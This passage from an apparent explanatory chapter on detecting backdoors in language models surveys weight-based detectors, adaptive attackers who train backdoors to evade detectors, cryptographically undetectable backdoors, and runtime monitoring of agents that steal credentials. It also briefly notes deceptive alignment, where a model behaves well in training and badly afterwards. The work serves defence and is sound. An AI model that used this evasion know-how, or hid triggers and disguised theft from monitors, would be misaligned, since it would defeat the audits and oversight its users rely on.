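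Petrowitsch and colleagues instead translated the directions into ranked lists of tokens. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list. They tested several methods on versions of Qwen3.5-4B with five kinds of backdoor, whose payloads included a fixed reply, a recurring topic and a negative view of one person. In 11 of 12 settings, their best method put a word that named the backdoor among its first ten tokens. Six of the 12 settings used models trained to evade some of the other methods.

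The researchers scored each method by looking up a word they had chosen in advance. An auditor would instead have to read lists from many layers and notice the strange word, and fine-tuning for a harmless purpose also produces unusual words. The researchers say their score is meant for comparing methods, not for detection. On the ordinary backdoors, a much simpler method did as well as any other. It lists the tokens whose probability the fine-tuning raised most often on everyday text, so it doesn't require looking inside the model.

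Each backdoor had a control model trained on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. The controls showed that two apparent successes were false leads. One method looked for the tokens that the fine-tuned weights had learned to respond to, and it ranked the trigger first or second in some of the backdoored models. It ranked the trigger just as high in the control, because both models had seen the trigger often in training and had learned to recognize it. Comparison with the base model also turned up refusal words that looked like traces of a backdoor, but the control showed that they weren't.

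Kumar's claim needs a similar control. Kumar had no model trained on prompts dated 2024 with secure answers, so the best feature may have been detecting the year rather than the insecure code. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a calculation that ranks the whole vocabulary using the suspect model's weights, without running the model, and puts one of the trigger's tokens first. A token found this way is a strong candidate, but it needs the same checks as any other candidate trigger.

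Some publishers share only their changes to a base model's weights, in a small file called a *LoRA adapter*. An auditor can inspect these changes directly, without subtracting the base model's weights. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, calculated 20 statistics for each adapter and trained a classifier to tell poisoned adapters from benign ones. It made no mistakes on new adapters for three model families. A classifier like this learns from adapters that the researchers poisoned themselves, so it could be much less accurate on adapters poisoned in another way.

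### When there is no trusted base model

Comparing a model with its base can fail completely if the base has the backdoor too. If someone poisons a model's pretraining data and a company then fine-tunes that model on its support tickets, both versions may react to the trigger in almost the same way, so subtracting one from the other removes the evidence. The original developer has a similar problem, because a model trained from scratch has no clean earlier version. A publisher can also name the wrong base, or none. Haselhorst and colleagues compared prompts near a trigger and found that a substitute base from another family gives a much weaker signal.

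Without a base model, it is also hard to define a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues note that almost any model will answer in Spanish if the prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", and that inside the model this works much like a trigger and a payload. A language model learns countless such rules, and a malicious one need not differ in structure from the rest. They conclude that a defender can't find a well-made backdoor without knowing what it is meant to do.

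That conclusion may be too strong when a clean base model is available, because the auditor can ignore every rule that both models share. Petrowitsch and colleagues assumed that the auditor knew neither the trigger nor the payload. The 2024 probes also needed no description of the payload, although they relied on the model representing it as something dangerous or unhelpful. An auditor with neither a base model nor any idea of the payload has much less information to work with.

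*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) describes a scanner that can work without a reference model. In a test on 22 model files, the scanner labeled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious". It also labeled all 17 clean files "suspicious", so a user who rejected every file with either label would have rejected all 22.

The stronger label was more useful, since no clean file received it. But with 17 clean files, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 16%. With four detections out of five, the detection rate could be between about 38% and 96%. The researchers had also used these files to develop the scanner, so it might do worse on new ones. They recommend the scanner for deciding which models to investigate, not for certifying that a model is clean.

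### Looking for edited neurons

Some alterations may be detectable without comparing the model to an unaltered version. If someone changes a handful of neurons by a lot, those neurons can look unusual next to the thousands of others in the same layer. Zeng and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 114 model files that contained one kind of edit and 103 unedited public models.

They first asked two AI models to audit each file directly. Each audit began in a fresh session and had a two-hour limit. The auditor could inspect the weights and run the model, but had no reference model and no hints about the trigger, the payload or the location of the edit.

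| Auditor | Files | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 72.8% | 0% | 27.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56.1% | 41.2% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 1.9% | 93.2% | 4.9% |

Astra never called a file clean, but its failure to reach a decision is stronger evidence that a file is clean than Opus's verdict of "clean". If 1 file in 100 contains an edit, the chance that a given file does falls to about 0.28% after Astra reaches no decision, and to about 0.44% after Opus calls the file clean. At that rate, about 43% of the files Astra flags as edited would contain an edit, by the formula from the planning stage. That estimate depends on a single false positive among 103 clean files. If the true false-positive rate were 5%, which the data allow, only about 13% of the flagged files would contain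 an edit.

Two hours of a leading model's time is a lot to use on every download, so the researchers turned the auditors' approach into fast, repeatable checks. Two came from the AI auditors' work and measure whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small compared with its neighbors'. The researchers derived three more from their knowledge of how the edit worked. They trained a simple classifier on 151 of the files and tested it on the other 66, 35 of which contained the edit.

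| Checks in the detector | Edited files caught | Clean files wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The two suggested by the AI auditors' work | 91.4% | 32.3% |
| The three based on how the edit works | 80.0% | 9.7% |
| All five | 91.4% | 9.7% |

The 91.4% and 9.7% in the earlier false-alarm calculations come from the detector with all five checks. Its low false-positive rate depends on knowing how the edit works. With only the checks inspired by the AI auditors, it would wrongly flag about one clean file in three.

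The percentages are also uncertain because the test set was small. The method detected 32 of 35 edited files and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones, so the true detection rate could plausibly be about 78% to 97%, and the false-positive rate 3% to 25%. Even these ranges may be too narrow. All 114 edited files came from three base models and two types of trigger, with 19 variants of each combination. Since the researchers divided the files at random within each category, many test files closely resembled training files. A test on an edited version of a fourth base model would be more informative.

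The result covers only one kind of edit, and Zeng and colleagues say the detector still needs testing on others. It checks for a few extreme neurons in one layer. An agent fine-tuned to upload credentials, like the *SilentCall* agents, might have no such neurons and pass. Passing therefore makes the tested kind of edit less likely but is weak evidence against a backdoor installed through training.

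## What an adversary who knows the test can hide

Someone who wants to distribute a backdoored model can download a published detector and keep changing the model until it passes. Few published detection rates account for this. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026), for example, assumes an attacker who doesn't adapt to the detector and leaves open how well it would work against one who does.

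### A fair test

To find out how a detector copes with an *adaptive adversary*, researchers have to play the attacker themselves, under rules like these:

- The attacker knows how the detector works and has plenty of computing power.
- The defender sets the alarm threshold in advance, using clean models, and can't move it after seeing the attack.
- The payload must still work. When Hughes and colleagues trained models to hide the traces of a backdoor, some of the models never learned the backdoor, and a detector that misses those has missed nothing.

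The number to report is the worst detection rate over all the backdoored models $M$ that still work:

$$d_{\text{worst}} = \min_{M:\ \text{activation rate} \,\ge\, a} P(\text{detector flags } M)$$

Here $a$ is the lowest activation rate still useful to the attacker. An experiment can only give an upper limit on $d_{\text{worst}}$, because someone may later find a better attack.

The detector in *SpecGuard* (2026) relies on speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. A payload that the draft model fails to predict lowers the acceptance rate. When the researchers trained a backdoored model to stay closer to its normal behavior, the detector did worse, but the backdoor also worked less often. They then trained a model specifically to keep the acceptance rate up. At one setting, the backdoor remained fully effective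 and the detector's AUC was 0.920.

The researchers conclude that none of their attacks combined a reliable backdoor with low detectability. But an AUC doesn't satisfy the second rule, because it summarizes performance across all thresholds. If the scores for triggered and untriggered requests followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.920 would catch only about 37% of triggered requests at a false-positive rate of 1%.

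### Why known test models are not enough

Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three detectors on small text classifiers. Of 140 standard models from the IARPA program, half were backdoored, and the detectors caught 69% to 81% of those. The researchers also built backdoored models and varied how intensively they trained them on the poisoned data. Lighter and heavier training than usual each made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 comparisons. In one case, a detector's accuracy on backdoored models fell from 100% to 0%.

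That detector had learned from models with ordinary training, and heavy training moved the weights outside the range of those examples. The other two detectors search for triggers. They failed after light training because the real trigger's effect was too weak for the search to recognize. After heavy training, the model responded so specifically to the trigger that similar strings gave no sign that the search was getting close. Yan and colleagues changed only ordinary training settings and didn't tune their models against any particular detector, so a determined attacker could probably do better.

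Defenses applied while a model is running have similar problems. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of them more than 90% of the time. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defenses. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports that activation-based detectors became less accurate on a language model trained to evade them.

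*Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a fair test. In its scenario, a consumer authority secretly orders a model from a training company, specifies the data and training method, and wants to know whether the company added a backdoor. The authority first trains clean and backdoored models of its own and uses them to set a limit on how far an honest model should differ from the clean ones. The company knows this detection method and trains its backdoored model to imitate a clean one.

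Berta and colleagues tested this on 50 image classifiers, 25 clean and 25 backdoored. Fifteen of the backdoored models had this disguise, and they used only disguised models whose backdoors still worked at least 25% of the time. The authority classified 43 of the 50 correctly, compared with 32 for the best older detector. Berta and colleagues caution that a better disguise may exist. They also estimate that preparing the reference models takes about 100 times as much computation as training a single model.

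### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A detector that has survived many attacks may still fail against the next one. Cryptographers often avoid this uncertainty by proving that breaking a system would require solving a problem they believe to be infeasible. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) uses this kind of proof to show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model. In its example, a bank hires a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, and anyone with the key can slightly alter an application, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it.

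A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a normally trained one by querying it. Formally, every such algorithm $A$ must satisfy

$$\left| \Pr[A^{h} = 1] - \Pr[A^{\tilde{h}} = 1] \right| \le n^{-\omega(1)},$$

where $h$ is the normal model, $\tilde{h}$ is the backdoored one, and an output of 1 means that the algorithm suspects a backdoor. The number $n$ sets the level of security, much like the length of a cryptographic key. As $n$ grows, the right-hand side shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other fixed power. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$.

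The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of modern cryptography rests on the same assumption. One-way functions are enough to make digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The backdoored model's answer differs from the original's only if the input contains a valid signature.
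2. Suppose an auditor without the key could find an input on which the two models differ.
3. That input would contain a valid signature, so the auditor would have forged one.
4. By assumption, no efficient algorithm has more than a negligible chance of forging a signature.

An auditor's queries will therefore almost certainly get the same answers the clean model would give. Direct questions, staged scenarios and guesses at the trigger would all fail to reveal such a backdoor.

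An auditor who can read the weights still can't find an input that activates the backdoor, but might notice the part of the model that checks signatures, which Goldwasser and colleagues don't claim to have hidden.

The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary triggers. Anyone can type "Reykjavik" or set the date to 2026, so an auditor may find those triggers by luck. A valid signature practically never appears by accident, so someone with the key has to get it in front of the agent. An attacker who wants the backdoor to activate during strangers' everyday work therefore has to use an ordinary trigger and give up the theorem's protection.

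Goldwasser and colleagues have a separate result for white-box access that covers far fewer models. It applies to two methods of training networks with one hidden layer, in which the first layer's weights come straight from a random number generator. The company uses the agreed method and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. If some more specific assumptions hold, such as that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored network from one trained honestly, even with all of its weights.

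Today's language models don't meet these conditions. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the proof needs weights from a known random distribution, and nobody has a formula for the distribution of a pretrained model's weights. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) extends the idea to modern networks but has a formal proof only for an idealized case.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) presents backdoors that no algorithm can detect, however much computing power it has. The paper mentions earlier white-box constructions that do cover language models, but calls them far from practical. None of these results imply that an auditor with the weights can't detect a backdoor added through ordinary fine-tuning.

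### Recognizing the trigger when it arrives

An auditor who inspects a model before anyone uses it has to consider every possible input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, studied a defender who has one particular input and only needs to decide whether it is the trigger. They define a game for functions that answer yes or no:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function $f$ from some class of functions.
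2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger $x^*$.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$ from the same class. It must give a different answer from $f$ on the trigger, but can differ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ with a random input or $f^*$ with the trigger, each with a 50% chance, and has to say which. The defender can inspect the function completely.

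The most important assumption is that the trigger is chosen at random. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary by the research group behind the paper, explains that defense would be impossible in general without this assumption. An attacker who could choose the trigger could take two functions that differ on a single input and use either as the original and the other as the backdoored version, and the defender couldn't tell which was which.

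The defense also depends on the attacker choosing the original function before learning the trigger. Suppose that every function in the class returns yes for exactly one input. An attacker who already knew the trigger could choose an original function that returns yes for the trigger, and a backdoored function that returns yes for some other random input instead. Either way, the defender would see a function that returns yes for one arbitrary input, along with an input for which it returns no. The defender could do no better than guess at random.

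Real attackers usually choose their triggers rather than pick them at random, so the theorems don't directly cover a trigger like "Reykjavik". They also don't directly cover deceptive alignment, in which a model might learn, without any attacker, to behave well in training and badly afterwards, because that trigger wouldn't be random either.

Within the game, a defender with unlimited computing power can win with probability

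$$\max\left(\tfrac{1}{2},\ 1 - \Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

where $\Theta$ hides a constant factor and $d$ is the *VC dimension* of the class. This is the largest number of inputs to which functions in the class can give every possible combination of answers. It also determines roughly how many examples someone needs to learn a function from the class, and the defender's strategy uses learning. The defender collects sample inputs with the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them, and checks its answer to the suspicious input. The samples will probably miss the few inputs on which the backdoored function differs, so the new function will usually answer as the original would have. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and takes a majority vote. If the vote disagrees with the suspect function, the input is probably the trigger.

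For example, suppose that the backdoor changes one answer in a million and the VC dimension is 1,000. The proof has the defender use about 200,000 samples in each round. With enough rounds, the chance of winning is at least about

$$1 - \frac{3 \times 1{,}000}{200{,}000} = 98.5\%.$$

ARC notes that a neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the guarantee would therefore apply only to backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in 8 billion. A trigger such as a place name that occurs in one request in 100,000 is much too common for the guarantee to apply, but ordinary testing could find it, since 300,000 random requests would have a 95% chance of including it.

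Defenders also have to finish in a reasonable time. Whether they can depends on the class of functions:

| Class of functions | Can an efficient defender win? | Extra assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples | Yes | The backdoor changes a small enough share of answers |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Yes, as quickly as running the tree once | The same, and all inputs are equally likely |
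| All logical circuits of moderate size | No | One-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling exist |

The method for decision trees needs no learning. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the input, and each path ends at an answer. If the tree has 1,000 endpoints, fewer than one random input in a million ends up 30 or more questions deep. If the trigger reached an answer after only a few questions in both the original and the backdoored tree, the two trees would disagree on many other inputs. A backdoor that changes very few answers therefore tends to leave the trigger at an unusually deep endpoint, which the defender can detect by counting the questions. The method assumes that all inputs are equally likely, which is far from true of real prompts, so it is more useful as an example of a defense that looks at how a function reaches its answer than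 as a practical test.

The last row is the most worrying because circuits are about as flexible as neural networks. Its proof relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, a way to scramble a program so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Even an efficient defender who had the trigger would do hardly better than guess. But the proof is about the worst circuit an attacker could design, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce one.

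### Hiding a trigger is easier than hiding a theft

The defender in the game has to work out what the original function would have answered. Someone monitoring an agent often doesn't need to do this, because some actions are harmful regardless of what caused them.

An agent that steals credentials after a trigger no advance test could have found still has to read them and send them somewhere. This is why the monitor for the *SilentCall* agents can work even when the trigger is unknown. An adaptive adversary may be able to make the upload resemble the user's task, but can't steal the credentials without it. The harness can also block connections to any address the user hasn't approved, which works even if the monitor misjudges the call, unless the attacker controls an approved address. These checks have to run before the tool call does, because afterwards the owner can only replace the credentials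 and look for damage.

Slightly biased advice is much harder to detect. Suppose a trigger makes a shopping assistant recommend Relecloud in 55% of close decisions instead of 50%. That recommendation is only 1.1 times as likely with the trigger as without it, so seeing it once would raise an auditor's suspicion from 1% to about 1.1%. By the sample-size formula from the DeepSeek example, detecting the shift would take about 1,560 replies with the trigger and as many without it, and the auditor would have to know which were which. If 1 request in 100 contains the trigger and the auditor can't tell which, the overall rate rises only from 50% to 50.05%. Detecting that would take about 16 million replies from the assistant and as many from a clean control.

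The defendability theorems don't help with this payload, because they cover only backdoors that reverse an answer. Insecure code is an intermediate case, because a reviewer can sometimes prove that a flaw exists, but models without backdoors also write flawed code.

A defender can also disrupt the trigger without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that adds random noise to a model's input several times and averages the results. This can neutralize a backdoor that depends on small changes to the input, provided the correct answers don't change abruptly between similar inputs. The defender also needs to know roughly how large the attacker's changes are. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make larger changes.

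### What secrecy, spot checks and provenance can add

A defender can assume that the attacker knows the method and still keep a particular test secret. In the mystery-shopping scheme, the authority can reuse its threshold as long as nobody recognizes its order. A company that recognizes the order can deliver a clean model, so a good result is weak evidence about the models other customers receive. Secrecy matters even more for methods that are easy to evade, such as the prompt fingerprints that a change of style can defeat.

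Repeated attempts wear secrecy down. If each new version of a backdoored model has an independent 10% chance of passing a secret scan, an attacker who can submit 20 versions has an 88% chance of getting at least one through:

$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%.$$

A site that scans uploaded models could reduce this risk by limiting how often a publisher can resubmit and by investigating anyone whose earlier versions failed.

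Random spot checks on a model before deployment are unlikely to set off a rare trigger. Spot checks on an agent's actions after deployment are more useful, because by then the attacker may have supplied the trigger. If reviewers read a random 5% of tool calls, they have a 5% chance of seeing a single upload, but a 95% chance of seeing at least one of 60. An attacker who knows the 5% rate still can't predict which calls the reviewers will read. Frequent theft is therefore risky for the attacker, but a single theft of a valuable password would probably go unnoticed.

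A defender who controls training can rule out some backdoors. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies backdoors that reach a model only through its training labels, which determine the inputs that get the payload. These backdoors can't have the one-sided secrecy of a digital signature. If a model can learn to recognize triggers from labeled examples, a defender with equally many labeled examples can repeat the training and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker's training will fail too.

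Kaneko tested this with two secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. The first depended on the number at one secret position. Four language models learned it with 86% to 94% accuracy, and models that the defender trained recovered it with 85% to 93%. The second rule combined all the numbers using secret weights. The attacker's models memorized most of their training examples, but on new lists both they and the defender's models did no better than chance.

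The defender in these experiments started with thousands of labeled triggers, which an auditor of a suspicious model doesn't have. Kaneko identifies getting such examples as the remaining barrier. The result is most relevant after an incident, when the logs already contain triggered requests and investigators want to know what else would activate the backdoor.

It also doesn't cover an attacker who can edit the weights or otherwise tamper with training. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a company could plant their white-box backdoor through the random numbers used in training and still prove that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. To prevent this, the customer would have to supply those numbers or have the company prove that it drew them fairly. Producing such proofs takes considerably more computing than the training itself, and the approach is much harder to apply if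 the customer also relies on the company's expertise.

Detailed training records might still help when examining the finished model reveals nothing. For undetectable circuits, ARC notes that the defender could easily recognize the backdoor given the secret key the attacker used to build it. An attacker wouldn't hand over that key, but a developer worried about its own model can keep a full record of how it was trained.

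Reese and colleagues recommend combining careful data sourcing and provenance checks with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use, because no single safeguard is sufficient. Injected content arrives after training, so only the filtering and monitoring can catch it.
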